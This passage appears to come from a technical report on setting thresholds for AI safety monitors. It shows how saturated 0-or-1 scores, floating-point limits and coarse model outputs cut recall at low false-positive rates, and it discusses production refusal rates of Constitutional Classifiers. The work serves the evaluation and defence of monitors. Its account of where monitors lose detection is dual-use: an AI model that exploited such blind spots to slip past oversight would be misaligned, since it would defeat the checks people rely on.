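Some monitors give almost every case a score of 0 or 1. If 3% of benign cases have a score of exactly 1, a threshold of 1 flags all of them, and any higher threshold flags nothing. No threshold gives an FPR of 1%, even if the monitor's yes-or-no answers are accurate.

Guards that reason before they answer tend to give scores at or near 0 or 1, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict by the time they give it. Na examined a three-billion-parameter guard that writes out its reasoning about a prompt, a response and sometimes an image. It scored 99.8% of cases as 0 or 1, and kept only about 10% of its recall at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. Na's own guard scores without reasoning and uses the whole range, with an expected calibration error of 4.3%. But calibration error is a poor guide to recall at a 1% FPR, so the comparison doesn't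 show how much detection a developer would gain by switching.

Karne found a less obvious form of saturation in gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI that also reasons before its verdict. Its 1% threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1, so numerical noise decided some verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of requests changed verdict from one run to the next, so Karne had to take a majority vote over three runs.

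The number format can be part of the problem. A common 32-bit format cannot distinguish probabilities closer to 1 than about 0.00000006, so any log-odds score above about 17 converts to a probability of exactly 1. At a base rate of 0.001, balanced training adds 6.9 to every log-odds score, which makes this more likely. Saving the log-odds instead of the probability avoids the loss, but it does not help if the monitor's output is already coarse, as when a language model writes its probability as a round number.

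For example, GPT-4o gave the emails only ten distinct scores, so its conformal threshold was the same for every limit from 0.1% to 1%, and its recall was 56%. Bista and colleagues then ran the model with some randomness in its output. One run per email gave a recall of 29%, while the average of three runs had 105 distinct scores and a recall of 73%, both at an FPR of about 0.5%. Averaging made the scores more informative for thresholding, but it tripled the cost.

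Breaking ties at random raised recall to 80% at an FPR of 1.1%. But about 17% of decisions then depended on a random number, so the same email could raise an alarm one day and not the next. That may be unacceptable for a bank or platform that has to explain its decisions.

### False alarms on live traffic

Running a monitor on real users' traffic removes the need to check whether a calibration set resembles that traffic. Anthropic reported that, in a sample of production conversations, Claude's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with its Constitutional Classifiers than without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for the successor, Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026).

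If those rates were FPRs, they would mean about 380 and 50 false alarms a day in the running example. A monitor that caught 90 of the 100 positives would have a precision of 19% at the first rate and 64% at the second. But the two figures measure slightly different things. The first is an increase in refusals, which leaves out conversations that the classifiers flag but the model would have refused anyway, and the second is a refusal rate over all traffic, which includes correct refusals. Measuring a rate of 0.05% with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 200,000 conversations, and someone has to read the refusals to find out how many were mistakes.
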